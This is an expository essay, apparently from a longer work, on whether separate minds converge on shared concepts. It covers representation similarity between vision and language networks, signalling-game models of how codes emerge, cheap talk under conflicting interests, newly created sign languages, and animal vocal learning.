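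### How to compare two networks

A network turns each input into a list of numbers, often thousands of them. Researchers compare two networks by looking at how each arranges the same set of items. They cannot compare the lists number by number, because the fifth number in one does not correspond to the fifth in the other, and the lists may differ in length.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap does this by asking which items lie close together. Suppose we have 1,000 photographs with captions, and we give the photographs to a vision network and the captions to a language network. For a photograph of an otter, we find the 10 other photographs with the most similar lists of numbers. We then find the 10 captions closest to the otter's caption. If 4 of those captions belong to 4 of those photographs, the overlap for the otter is 4/10, or 0.4. The score for the two networks is the average over all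 the items:

score = (1/n) Σ |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / k

where n is the number of items, k is the number of neighbours, and Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the two sets of neighbours of item i. If the networks had nothing in common, each neighbour in one set would have a 10 in 999 chance of appearing in the other, so the score would be about 0.01.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a global measure of how similar two networks are. For each network, it takes a table of how similar every item is to every other, adjusted for the average, and calculates how closely the two tables match overall. A score of 1 means the tables have the same pattern. A few broad contrasts, such as animals against buildings, can dominate the score. Neighbour overlap depends only on which items are closest, not on how close they are.

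Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision networks with each other. Those that performed well on a standard set of tasks had similar representations, while those of the weaker networks varied more. They then used 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images to measure the neighbour overlap between vision networks and language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the vision networks, although most of the vision networks were trained without captions.

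### Correcting for chance

Large networks can score higher on such measures even when they have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons. First, when a network produces more numbers per item than there are items in the test, accidental resemblances push CKA up. Second, since nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks correspond, researchers usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper networks have more layers to compare, so a high score is more likely to occur by chance.

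Their correction is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the photographs, and then repeat the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. Hundreds of shuffles show what scores chance produces. If s is the real score and τ is the level that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, then

calibrated score = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

for a measure with a maximum of 1. A raw score of 0.5 looks respectable, but if τ is 0.4, the calibrated score is only 0.17.

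Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language networks, using 1,024 images and captions, as Huh and colleagues had. Before calibration, CKA rose steadily with the ability of the language model, with a correlation of 0.86. After calibration, the correlation fell to 0.45, and the scores no longer increased systematically with size. Other global measures behaved the same way. The correlation for neighbour overlap, however, stayed near 0.85. The networks increasingly had the same items as neighbours but did not place them at the same distances. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, named after Plato's student, that networks converge on which things are near each other. They found the same pattern when they compared video networks with language models.

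### What happens with millions of items

In a set of 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. Two networks will then have the same nearest neighbour for it because there is no good alternative. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding more images and captions. On average, a vision network and a language model shared 13.5% of an item's 10 nearest neighbours among 1,024 items, but 0.8% among 15 million. The lower figure is still far above chance, which is less than one in a million, but the two networks rarely have the same close neighbours in the larger set.

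The drop is not just a side effect of using more data. When Koepke and colleagues compared two vision networks or two language models on equally large sets, the overlap stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. The overlap between vision and language also held steady when they set the number of neighbours at 1% of the items. One per cent of 15 million is 150,000, which is closer to a broad category than to a set of near matches. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so Koepke and colleagues conclude that the "local" agreement Gröger and colleagues found was agreement about broad categories.

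For example, given enough photographs, the vision network matches a car to another in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption to one about the same model of car. Both matches are sensible. Longer captions improve the agreement between vision and language, but when Koepke and colleagues used captions of up to 500 words for a standard set of labelled photographs, the improvement stopped at between 100 and 250 words. On a measure that ranks every pair of items by similarity, vision and language agreed only 51–58% as well as two vision networks did. The figure was higher on CKA, at 83–92%, because CKA mostly reflects the broad contrasts that both share.

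Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models to see whether better ones still resembled vision networks more closely. The resemblance levelled off among the newest models when ability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge, but the earlier trend partly continued on the measures of text prediction and common sense that Huh and colleagues had used. Koepke and colleagues compare the result to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that each animal has its own perceptual world, or *Umwelt*. A tick perceives gradients of heat and a bat perceives echoes, and such worlds may overlap only in part.

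Broad agreement may be enough for two minds to start communicating. If both distinguish cars from dogs, they can share a word for each without agreeing on which two cars are most alike. Their smaller disagreements would matter when they met something new, such as a three-wheeled van, and had to decide whether to call it a car.

### Connections and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues mixed up two differences between their measures. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. If only one score survives calibration, we cannot tell which difference is responsible.

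To separate them, You and colleagues devised a global measure that ignores distances. For each network, they connect all the items into a tree with the smallest possible total length. A tree of n items always has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that appear in both networks' trees. They tested 204 pairs of vision and language networks on 1,024 items. Every pair scored significantly above chance after calibration, and larger networks generally scored higher.

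They then counted a link or a neighbour fully only if the two networks gave it the same length. Each shared link received the weight

w = exp(−|ln(a/b)| / τ)

where a and b are its lengths in the two networks, adjusted for overall scale, and τ here sets how much difference is acceptable. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.39 when τ is 0.1, and almost zero when τ is 0.01. At the first setting, neighbour overlap kept 39% of its original score and link overlap 35%. At the second, both kept less than 6%. A stricter test is bound to lower the scores, so the more informative result is that larger networks also lost much of their advantage. The networks resemble two underground maps that show the same lines between stations but place the stations at different distances.

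The new measure is still partly local, because the shortest tree always includes each item's link to its single nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. That may be why the two scores ranked the 204 pairs in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.968. You and colleagues also used the small Wikipedia set, so their results do not rule out the objection that the agreement is only about broad categories.

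Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose that neighbours match better than distances across networks because each network represents an object roughly as a sum of its attributes. An otter has fur, swims and eats fish. It shares all three attributes with a seal but only fur with a squirrel, so most networks will place it nearer the seal. The networks may give fur different importance, though, which changes the distances. In support, Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and other text networks match more closely on common words than on rare ones. Shared attributes would also help two minds converse, since either could describe an unfamiliar animal by listing attributes the other already knew.

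### Similarity without learning

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) tested whether the similarity between language models comes from learning. They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness to 14 language models and to untrained versions with random internal settings. The untrained models had an average similarity score (CKA) of 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 for the trained ones. Usama and Chang conclude that the models start out alike because they have similar designs, and that training makes them less alike.

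The inflation of CKA in large networks does not explain this result, because neighbour overlap was also higher in the untrained models, at 0.592 against 0.435. Another possible explanation is that a network with random settings can preserve similarities already in the text, such as shared words, so two such networks would match without having learned anything. Either way, a high score between two language models is poor evidence that they have learned the same concepts. The result weakens comparisons between photographs and captions less, because a photograph of an otter and the word "otter" share no raw features for a random network to preserve.

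Usama and Chang also found that trained models were much more alike in their earlier layers, which take in the problem, than in their later ones, where CKA was only 0.274. This difference need not prevent understanding, since two people can interpret a question the same way and still work out their answers differently.

A more serious objection is that similar arrangements may be about different things. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, draw on a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a pattern in someone's brain occurs when they see a dog, and also when they mistake a horse for a dog in poor light. We can't tell from the correlation alone whether the pattern means "dog" or "dog, or horse in poor light". A measure of similarity between two networks has the same limitation. Landau and Keren suggest studying what a network uses a representation for,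 since that may settle what the representation is about. For communication, this means observing what another creature does with a signal as well as what triggers it.

### Language models and brains

Brains are a useful comparison because nobody designed them. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies that used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity. In most studies, people in a scanner read or heard a story, and a model processed the same words. Researchers then fitted a formula to predict the brain activity from the model's internal numbers and tested how well the predictions correlated with the real activity.

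If both brains and models converge on one representation of reality, better models should predict brain activity better. Several of the studies found this. Antonello and colleagues, for example, found that accuracy rose with the logarithm of the model's size. But a larger model also has more internal numbers to put into the formula, which could improve its predictions on their own. To allow for this, Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size and design, and found that the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed.

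Other results in the review are hard to reconcile with the idea that models steadily converge on one representation. Hosseini and colleagues found that a model trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, already predicted brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions. Training models to follow instructions improved the match by an average of 6% in one study, but made no significant difference in another that accounted for model size. López-Cardona and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the evidence supports the Platonic hypothesis. That seems too generous, since the control with untrained models undermines the trend with size that the hypothesis predicts. Some of the similarity does seem real, because Merlin and Toneva still found a match in language areas of the brain after accounting for individual words and for how well the model predicted the next word.

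### Data that people chose

The strongest objection to using any of this as evidence about separate minds is that the networks learned from material people made. People photograph faces, pets and meals, usually with the subject in the middle of the frame, and write about whatever interests them. A vision network and a language model could resemble each other because both learned from these choices. Koepke and colleagues think the broad agreement they found is to be expected from overlapping internet data. The comparisons with brains have the same weakness, because the models learned from the writing of people much like those whose brains were scanned.

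One reply is that some of these networks learned without being told the categories. The main vision network in the study by Koepke and colleagues, for example, learned from images without captions or labels. Although people's choices put many dogs in its data, dogs resemble one another regardless of those choices. The reply is persuasive for dogs, but people who center one animal in a photograph have already partly divided the scene into objects.

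The early layers of vision networks provide better evidence. Huh and colleagues note that these layers commonly develop detectors for edges at particular angles, as biological visual systems do. Animals had such detectors long before photography, so the similarity probably reflects the structure of images in general. But edges at particular angles are much simpler than the concepts people would want words for.

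Defenders can also say that human data are informative because people had to predict the world too, and would not have kept the word "river" if it were useless. This is true, but it makes the networks weak additional evidence, because they all learned from data that people had already shaped. A better test would use recordings that people did not select, such as those from cameras attached to wild animals or sensors unlike any human sense. If the networks still grouped things into trees, rivers and animals, the case for shared concepts would be much stronger. Even then, the groupings might hold only for minds of roughly our size and speed, since a creature as small as a bacterium would have little use for the concept of a river.

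### When the senses differ

People blind from birth show what happens when one of the usual senses is missing. The philosopher John Locke thought they could memorise facts about colour but not understand it. The psychologist Marina Bedny and her colleagues have tested this claim in several studies.

In *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye* (2019), Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues asked blind and sighted adults to judge how similar pairs of verbs were in meaning. For verbs of seeing, the two groups gave indistinguishable answers. Both separated a brief look, as in "peek", from a long one, as in "stare". They also distinguished verbs for giving off light by brightness and steadiness, separating "blaze" from both "glow" and "flash".

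The results for colour were more mixed. Kim, Bedny and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs are red, but reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both groups thought two bananas or two stop signs were more likely to match in colour than two cars, and they gave similar explanations. A banana's colour depends on the kind of thing it is and a stop sign's on its purpose, whereas a car can be almost any colour.

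In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked blind and sighted people to compare animals by size, shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups disagreed most about colour, even though sighted people found it the easiest of these visual features to put into words. This suggests that blind people do not simply remember what others have told them. They seemed to work out much of what they knew from the kind of animal and where it lives. They might infer that a bat has fur because it is a mammal, without ever having heard anyone say so.

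These results suggest that two minds can share a concept without sharing the sense that normally supplies it. They are weaker evidence about aliens, because blind and sighted people have the same kind of brain and share much other experience. Blind people also learned these concepts with the help of a language that sighted people already spoke. A creature with neither sight nor a language in common with us could not ask what "yellow" means until we had agreed on some signals with it.

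## Social need and the origin of agreed signals

People can agree on what a new word means by discussing it, but the first agreed signals must have arisen in some other way, because their users had no words to discuss them with. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis described a simple game in which two parties who need to coordinate can settle on a code without already having a language.

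### Lewis's signalling game

In a signalling game, a sender knows the state of the world and a receiver, who does not, has to act. One of Lewis's examples is the story of Paul Revere. The sexton of a Boston church could see which way British troops were coming and hung lanterns in the tower to tell Revere, who could not see the troops. He hung one lantern if they were coming by land and two if by sea.

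Suppose the two routes are equally likely and Revere can prepare for either. If he prepares for the right one, both men get a payoff of 1, and otherwise both get 0. Each man has four possible rules, and the table gives the average payoff for every combination.

| Sexton's rule | Revere reads one as land, two as sea | Revere reads one as sea, two as land | Revere always prepares for land | Revere always prepares for sea |
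|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for land, two for sea | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two for land, one for sea | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always one | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always two | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Two of the sixteen combinations are perfect codes, and they are equally good. In the twelve combinations with a payoff of 1/2, the lanterns don't affect how often Revere is right, because the sexton ignores the troops or Revere ignores the lanterns. This failure can persist because the sexton gains nothing by matching the lanterns to the troops if Revere ignores the lanterns, and Revere gains nothing by looking at them if the sexton ignores the troops.

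Lewis had in mind rational people who choose a rule by considering what the other will do. Creatures without language may not reason this way, which would make the game a poor model of how communication began. The philosopher Brian Skyrms and others therefore studied what happens when the players only repeat what has worked before.

### Learning a code by trial and error

Imagine the sender has an urn for each state and the receiver has an urn for each signal. The sender's urns each start with one ball marked A and one marked B, for the two signals. The receiver's urns each start with one ball marked 1 and one marked 2, for the two acts. When state 1 occurs, the sender draws from urn 1 and sends the signal marked on the ball. The receiver then draws from the urn for that signal and performs the act marked on its ball. Both players put their balls back. If the act was right, each also adds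 another ball of the same kind to the urn they used.

Suppose that state 1 occurs in the first round and, by chance, the sender draws A and the receiver draws 1. The sender's urn 1 now holds two As and one B, and the receiver's urn A holds two 1s and one 2. The next time state 1 occurs, the chance of success is (2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/2), or 61%. In state 2 the chance has fallen to 42%, because signal A now tends to produce the wrong act. But the players are now more likely to succeed in state 2 with signal B (1/4) than with signal A (1/6), so their next success there will probably strengthen B. One chance success has made both players more likely to adopt the code in which A means 1 and B means 2.

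Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues proved in *Learning to signal* that if the two states are equally likely, this process leads with probability 1 to a perfect code, with the share of successful rounds approaching 100% as the game goes on. The two possible codes are equally likely to emerge. Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues point out in *Some dynamics of signaling games* that learners of this kind only have to notice their own payoffs and may not know that another player exists.

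Natural selection can also produce a code in creatures that inherit their signals. Skyrms (2008) reports in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* that, in models where creatures with more successful rules leave more offspring, almost every starting population reaches one of the two perfect codes, again provided that the states are equally likely. So two creatures with a common interest and some way of repeating what works can develop a code from nothing, at least when there are only two things to say.

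### Codes that are only partly successful

With three states, the players can get stuck with a signaling system that only partly works. Barrett and Zollman (2008), in *The Role of Forgetting in the Evolution and Learning of Language*, describe a case in which the sender uses signal 1 for both state 1 and state 2, and uses signals 2 and 3 interchangeably for state 3. The receiver guesses between acts 1 and 2 after signal 1, and performs act 3 after signal 2 or 3. The players always succeed in state 3 and succeed half the time in states 1 and 2, so their average success rate is (1/2 + 1/2 + 1)/3 = 2/3.

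A perfect code exists, but neither player can move towards it alone. If the sender starts using signal 2 for state 2, the receiver still responds with act 3, which is wrong. If the sender also keeps signal 1 for state 1 and signal 3 for state 3, the average falls from 2/3 to 1/2. The receiver has no reason to change either, because the sender has only ever used signal 2 for state 3.

Barrett and Zollman simulated how often this happens. They ran each game 1,000 times, with a million rounds per run, and counted a run as a failure if the players still succeeded less than 80% of the time at the end. The failure rate was 9.6% with three states, 21.9% with four, and 59.4% with eight. Even the failed runs did much better than guessing. With eight states, every run ended with a success rate of at least one half, while guessing would succeed one time in eight.

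Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, proved that whenever there are at least three states and three signals, learners of this kind can end up with both synonyms (several signals for one state) and ambiguous signals (one signal for several states). Human languages have both, as with "sofa" and "couch", or the two meanings of "bank". English speakers can usually tell from context which kind of bank someone means, but the receiver in the game has only the signal.

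Some of these failures come from the learning rule, which never discards an old habit. Barrett and Zollman also tried a rule that adds two balls after a success and removes one after a failure. With eight states, the share of runs in the highest band of success rose from 40.6% to 88.8%. Since most animals forget, and many learn from failure, the simple urn model probably makes the problem look harder than it is.

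A harder problem arises when some states are much more likely than others. If a predator is absent on nine days out of ten, a receiver who always behaves as if it were absent will be right 90% of the time without listening to anyone. Skyrms notes that whole populations can settle into a pattern in which receivers ignore the signals and senders have no reason to send informative ones. For real animals, however, being wrong on the tenth day may be fatal. A large enough difference in payoffs makes it worth listening for rare events, which could help explain why so many species have alarm calls.

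### Why separate populations would have different codes

The same symmetry that lets learners reach a code prevents anyone from predicting which code they will reach. With n states and n signals, the sender can pair the first state with any of n signals, the second with any of the n − 1 that remain, and so on. The number of perfect codes is therefore

n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 2 × 1

which is 2 for two states, 6 for three and 3,628,800 for ten. If two populations face the same ten states and have the same ten signals, and each settles on a perfect code at random, the probability that they choose the same code is 1 in 3,628,800. On average they will agree about only one signal, and this average remains one however many states there are.

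Social need can therefore explain why a population has a code, but not why it has that particular code. Two species that both needed to warn of predators, point out food and call for help might develop signals for all three and still not understand each other. The calculation overstates their chance of understanding each other, because it assumes that they divide the world into the same ten states.

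It also assumes that every pairing of signal and state is equally likely, which is often false. A person who mimes drinking is more likely to mean water than fire. A faint sound is a poor alarm, so selection would favour a loud one in many species. Where signals resemble what they stand for, or suit only some uses, separate populations might agree more often than they would by chance. But that agreement would come from the environment and the creatures' bodies, not from the need to coordinate.

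### When interests conflict

Lewis's players want the same thing, but real senders and receivers often do not. A hungry chick and its parent both want the chick to survive, but the chick wants somewhat more food than the parent wants to give. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a sender and receiver with partly conflicting interests can tell each other when signals take no effort or resources to send and the receiver cannot check them.

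Let the chick's hunger, ω, be any number from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. The parent chooses an amount of food, a, and wants it to equal ω. The chick wants it to equal ω + b, where b is the chick's bias. Each party's loss is the square of the distance from what it wants:

parent's loss = (a − ω)²
chick's loss = (a − ω − b)²

If the parent believed exact reports of hunger, the chick would do better by exaggerating by b. The parent would learn to subtract b, and the chick would then exaggerate more. As *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) notes, the chick can reveal its exact hunger in a stable arrangement only if b = 0. Vague reports can survive, however. Sobel and Crawford showed that in a stable arrangement the sender in effect says only which of several ranges the truth lies in. The largest possible number of ranges, in the form that *On the Price of Transparency* (2023)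 gives, is

N = ⌈−1/2 + 1/2 √(1 + 2/b)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. If b is 1/20, the expression inside the brackets is about 2.7, so the chick can send at most three distinguishable messages. Their boundaries lie at 2/15 and 7/15.

A chick whose hunger is 2/15 shows why these boundaries are stable. The parent gives each message the amount in the middle of its range, which is 1/15 for the lowest and 3/10 for the next. This chick wants 2/15 + 1/20, or 11/60, which is halfway between the two amounts, so it gains nothing by exaggerating. A slightly less hungry chick prefers the smaller meal, and a slightly hungrier one prefers the larger. The highest range is four times as wide as the lowest because a parent has more reason to believe a chick that claims to need little.

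A bias of 1/4 or more allows only one range, so the parent learns nothing from any message. With a smaller bias, both parties benefit from communicating. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), which uses this game to test language models, gives formulas for the losses. With a bias of 1/20, three messages reduce the parent's average loss from 0.083 to 0.016 and the chick's from 0.086 to 0.018. Complete honesty would reduce them further, to 0 for the parent and 0.0025 for the chick, but the chick could then gain by exaggerating. It is also always stable for the parent to ignore every message, so a code may not arise even when the conflict is small.

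Signals can be more reliable when sending them is a burden. If begging uses energy and a well-fed chick gains less from a meal, begging may be worthwhile only for a hungry chick. Biologists have often explained honest signals this way, but Huttegger and colleagues report that the burdens observed in experiments and in the field are generally too small for the explanation to work. They describe an alternative in which signals impose little burden and are only partly honest, and receivers respond only some of the time.

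Chance can also favour honesty in small groups. Huttegger and colleagues describe a game in which the receiver wants to match its act to the state, which is "high" 40% of the time, but the sender always wants the receiver to choose the act that suits "high". No stable arrangement in this game conveys any information. Yet a small population in which successful rules spread and new ones occasionally appear spends 57% of its time signalling perfectly. The sender gains 0.40 on average when the population moves from useless signals to honest ones, but could gain only another 0.12 by cheating, so honesty spreads more easily than cheating. The effect fades as the population grows. These models suggest that minds with somewhat different aims could still develop a code, but it would probably be coarser than the codes of close allies.

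### Deaf children without a sign language

Deaf children whose hearing parents do not sign provide evidence about how people develop signals without an existing language. Many of these children cannot hear enough speech to learn it, and some do not meet a signer for years. They communicate with their families through gestures, which researchers call homesign.

The psychologist Susan Goldin-Meadow has studied homesign since the 1970s. For *Spontaneous sign systems created by deaf children in two cultures* (1998), she and Carolyn Mylander filmed four deaf children in the United States and four in Taiwan playing at home with their mothers. The children joined gestures into strings and tended to put them in a consistent order, with the object before the action, as in "cheese eat". They also expressed more than one idea in a single string. Their mothers' gestures had much less of this structure.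 The American and Taiwanese children's gestures were more like each other than like those of the children's own mothers.

Homesign does not fit easily with the view that codes come from coordination. In Lewis's game, sender and receiver adjust to each other until they share a code, but the mothers did not adopt their children's ways of combining gestures. The children's need to be understood explains why they gestured at all, but the consistent order of their gestures seems to have come largely from the children themselves.

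### New sign languages in Nicaragua and the Negev

When homesigners meet, they can develop a shared language. Before the 1970s, deaf people in Nicaragua had little contact with one another. In 1977 a special education centre opened in Managua, and a vocational school followed a few years later. The teachers had little success teaching Spanish and lip-reading, but the pupils gestured to each other in the playground and on the buses. They developed these gestures into Nicaraguan Sign Language, which younger children learned as they arrived.

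Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek compared successive groups of these signers in *Children Creating Core Properties of Language* (2004). They showed a cartoon to 30 deaf signers, ten who had arrived at the school in each of three periods, and to ten hearing Spanish speakers. In one scene, a cat that has swallowed a bowling ball rolls down a steep street. The researchers looked at how each person described the manner of movement (rolling) and its path (down).

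When hearing people gestured as they spoke, they showed the cat's rolling and its descent at once, for example by circling a hand while lowering it. The oldest group of signers mostly did the same. The two younger groups usually made separate signs, one for rolling and then one for descending. Separate signs are less like the event, in which the cat rolls and descends at the same time, but they let a signer use "roll" again with a different direction. Younger signers could also show that the two signs belonged to one event by signing "roll", then "descend", then "roll" again.

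The older signers could already describe the scene, so an urgent need to communicate does not fully explain the change. Senghas and colleagues attribute it to how children learn, by breaking a signal into parts and recombining them. Need may have brought the signers together and given them a reason to agree on signs, while each new group gave those signs more structure as it learned them. Experiments on iterated learning, in which each learner copies the one before, directly test how learning adds structure.

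*The emergence of grammar* (2005), by Wendy Sandler, Irit Meir and colleagues, describes Al-Sayyid Bedouin Sign Language, which arose in a village in Israel's Negev desert. The community is about 200 years old, and an inherited form of deafness appeared there roughly 70 years before the paper was published. About 150 of the community's 3,500 members were deaf, and many hearing members signed too. The researchers recorded second-generation signers telling stories and describing short films. These signers usually put the subject first, then the object, then the verb, as in "woman apple eat". The local Arabic dialect, Hebrew and Israeli Sign Language all use different basic word orders, so the signers had probably not borrowed theirs.

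Sandler and colleagues reported in *The gradual emergence of phonological form in a new language* (2011) that the Al-Sayyid sign language lacked a clear system of meaningless, reusable parts, which linguists had often treated as basic. Spoken words are made of such parts, like the "p" and "b" that distinguish "pin" from "bin", and established sign languages reuse a limited set of handshapes, places and movements. Al-Sayyid signers varied a good deal in how they formed the same sign. People could therefore use the language in everyday life for decades before it developed this feature.

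### What human inventors have in common

These cases show that people can create a language without copying an existing one. But all the inventors had human brains, so if deaf children in Taiwan and the United States put objects before actions, they may have inherited a tendency to do so.

In *The natural order of events* (2008), Goldin-Meadow, Özyürek and colleagues tested this tendency by asking hearing speakers of English, Spanish, Chinese and Turkish to describe events with their hands alone. Whatever order their own languages used, the adults mostly gestured the person acting first, then the thing acted on and then the action, which is also the order in the Al-Sayyid language. This order might reflect something about events, since an action needs somebody to act and usually something to act on. It might equally reflect how human brains represent events, and studying people alone cannot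 show which explanation is right.

The new languages also do not show that need is sufficient for language in general. Deaf people in Nicaragua developed a language soon after they came into contact with one another, but apes and wolves have lived in groups for millions of years without developing one. The human cases show only the effect of contact in a species that was already capable of language.

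### Why so many social species have no language

Social need seems to produce signals in a wide range of organisms. Skyrms lists the dances of bees, the alarm calls of many species, and bacteria that release molecules to sense how many others are nearby. Most social animals lack a large, open-ended code, so any theory that derives language from social need has to explain why so many species that need to coordinate have developed only a few signals.

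A species may not combine signals partly because a few separate ones are enough. A species that needs to distinguish ten situations can manage with ten calls. Combining signals saves effort only when there is much more to say. A creature with ten signals for animals and ten for actions can describe 100 events, but this is no advantage if only five of those events ever affect what others should do.

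Signals in Lewis's basic game also cannot be combined, because each one stands for a whole state. In an extended version that Skyrms describes, two senders each see part of the situation. One sends "red" or "green", the other sends "blue" or "yellow", and the receiver needs both signals to identify which of four states has occurred. Selection can produce this arrangement, but the receiver's rule treats each pair of colours as a separate item. A receiver who had learned what to do after "red, blue", "red, yellow" and "green, blue" would still have to learn "green, yellow" separately. A person who knows what "red" and "square" mean does not need to learn "red square" separately.

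The burden of sending and attending to signals can also keep a species silent when everyone would benefit from signalling. Skyrms gives an example in which state 1 occurs a third of the time, sending the signal for it lowers the sender's payoff by 0.3, and listening lowers the receiver's by 0.1. With a perfect code, each party would gain 0.9 on average. If the sender stays silent and the receiver always does what suits state 2, each gains only 0.67. But the silence can last indefinitely, because a sender who starts signalling to a receiver who isn't listening ends up worse off, as does a receiver who starts listening to a silent sender.

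These explanations are plausible but easy to apply after the fact. Researchers can attribute a species' rich code to great need, or a poor code to little need or large drawbacks. The claim that need produces language is testable only if they can measure need independently of how a species communicates, for instance by counting the different tasks its members do together. Chimpanzees hunt, form alliances and settle quarrels, and it is not obvious that early humans had so much more to coordinate.

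Another possibility is that most species lack some ability that the urns leave out. In *Mind model seems necessary for the emergence of communication*, Lőrincz, Gyenes and colleagues simulated a two-state game in which sending and listening both carried a penalty. Until the players have a code, they incur these penalties without any reward. Learners that did not take each other into account often stopped communicating before a code could form, and failed more often as the penalties rose. When a learner could observe the other's rewards and use them to choose its own behaviour, the pair often succeeded every time, even when the penalties were high.

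More sophisticated reasoning did not always help. When both players tried to anticipate how the other would respond to them, they succeeded only about half the time, perhaps like two people in a corridor who keep stepping aside in the same direction. Lőrincz and colleagues also found that the learners did not need this ability if one player's behaviour stayed fixed, because the other could then learn from it as from a teacher. The title of their paper is therefore too strong. Argiento and colleagues did not need mind models in a game where signals carried no penalty, and the simulations show only that an interest in what the other player wants can help greatly when signals do carry one.

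### Grice on what a speaker means

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account of how human communication depends on recognising intentions. In *Meaning* (1957), he distinguished two uses of the word "mean". Spots can mean measles without anyone intending them to tell us anything. But a person who means something by a remark intends to produce an effect in an audience by getting the audience to recognise that very intention.

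Grice illustrated this with a man who wants to tell Mr X that Mrs X is being too friendly with someone else. If he shows Mr X a photograph of the two together, Mr X will reach that conclusion whether or not he thinks the man wanted him to. If the man draws a picture of them instead, Mr X will learn something only if he realises that the man is trying to tell him something. In Grice's sense, the man means something only when he uses the drawing.

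The learners with urns have codes but no speaker's meaning, since they have no intentions about each other. Their success shows that communication does not require speaker's meaning, but the urns help only with signals and states that the learners have met many times before. A traveller who holds up an empty bottle to a stranger can get water at the first attempt, although the two have no code for bottles. The stranger works out the most likely reason for the gesture.

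Recognising intentions would therefore be very useful between minds with different codes, but for this to work they would need to share other things too. The stranger knows that people get thirsty and that bottles hold water. A creature that absorbed moisture through its skin might recognise that the traveller wanted something but not know what.

### Tomasello's answer and his critics

The psychologist Michael Tomasello argues that humans have language because we cooperate in a special way, which he calls shared intentionality. *The SocialAI School* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2023) summarises his account of how it develops. At around nine months, children start to understand that they and a partner are working together towards one goal. At around three years, they develop collective intentionality, which extends this sense of "we" to a whole group and its norms. In *Origins of Human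 Communication* (2008), Tomasello argues that pointing and miming came before conventional languages, and that both depend on a shared understanding of what people are doing together.

Michael Tomasello's best-known evidence comes from a test in which an experimenter hides food or a toy in one of several containers and points to the right one. Infants of 14 months usually understand. Chimpanzees often choose at random, although they can follow the direction of a point. In *Chimpanzees are more skillful in competitive than in cooperative cognitive tasks* (2004), Brian Hare and Tomasello found that chimpanzees did better when the experimenter reached for the container as if trying to get the food. Tomasello concludes that chimpanzees understand what others want but do not expect anyone to inform them helpfully. If he is right, that is why apes have not developed a language from need alone,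 and intelligent aliens who did not cooperate closely might not have one either.

In *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* (2019), David Leavens, Kim Bard and William Hopkins object that researchers have often compared apes from institutions with children from families, and have tested the apes through bars while the children sat with a parent. Differences in results might therefore come from upbringing or testing conditions instead of species. Heidi Lyn, Jamie Russell and Hopkins had already found, in *The impact of environment on the comprehension of declarative communication in apes* (2010), that apes raised among people who used language with them understood pointing better than apes with a more ordinary captive upbringing. Dogs are another difficulty, because many follow pointing well, but few people would credit them with everything Tomasello includes in shared intentionality.

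The philosopher Richard Moore argues in *Gricean communication and cognitive development* (2017) that recognising intentions is less demanding than many of Grice's readers suppose. On the usual interpretation, a speaker must think about what the hearer thinks the speaker intends. Yet young children communicate long before they can pass standard false-belief tests. Moore thinks a speaker need only get someone's attention and make it clear that they want a response, which some apes may also do with gestures.

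The criticisms weaken Tomasello's sharp distinction between humans and other apes more than his claim that cooperation is important. Apes raised among people still do not develop anything like a human language, so some difference remains to be explained. But upbringing can change what apes do only if they already have the capacity to learn from it, so the gap in ability between humans and apes may be smaller than the gap in behavior between humans and wild apes.

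## Learning and transmission in animals that evolved separately

Apes are poor at copying sounds. Chimpanzees can learn gestures and human-made symbols, but they inherit most of their calls. Canaries are much more distantly related to us, but they learn their songs by listening to other canaries, much as children learn to talk. Vocal learning is therefore a better test of convergence than anything we share with apes. Learned signals also face a pressure that inherited calls don't, because they last only if each generation learns them from the one before.

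### Which animals imitate sounds

*Insights into Convergent Evolution From Studying Amino Acid Patterns in Independent Lineages* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) lists songbirds, parrots and hummingbirds as vocal learners among birds, and bats, whales and dolphins, seals, elephants and humans among mammals. Most of these groups have relatives that do not imitate sounds, so the simplest explanation is that the ability arose about eight times. Family trees based on whole genomes support this for birds, because the three groups do not form a single branch. But songbirds and parrots are fairly close relatives. If their common ancestor could learn sounds, the two groups would count as one origin, and some of their non-learning relatives would have lost the ability.

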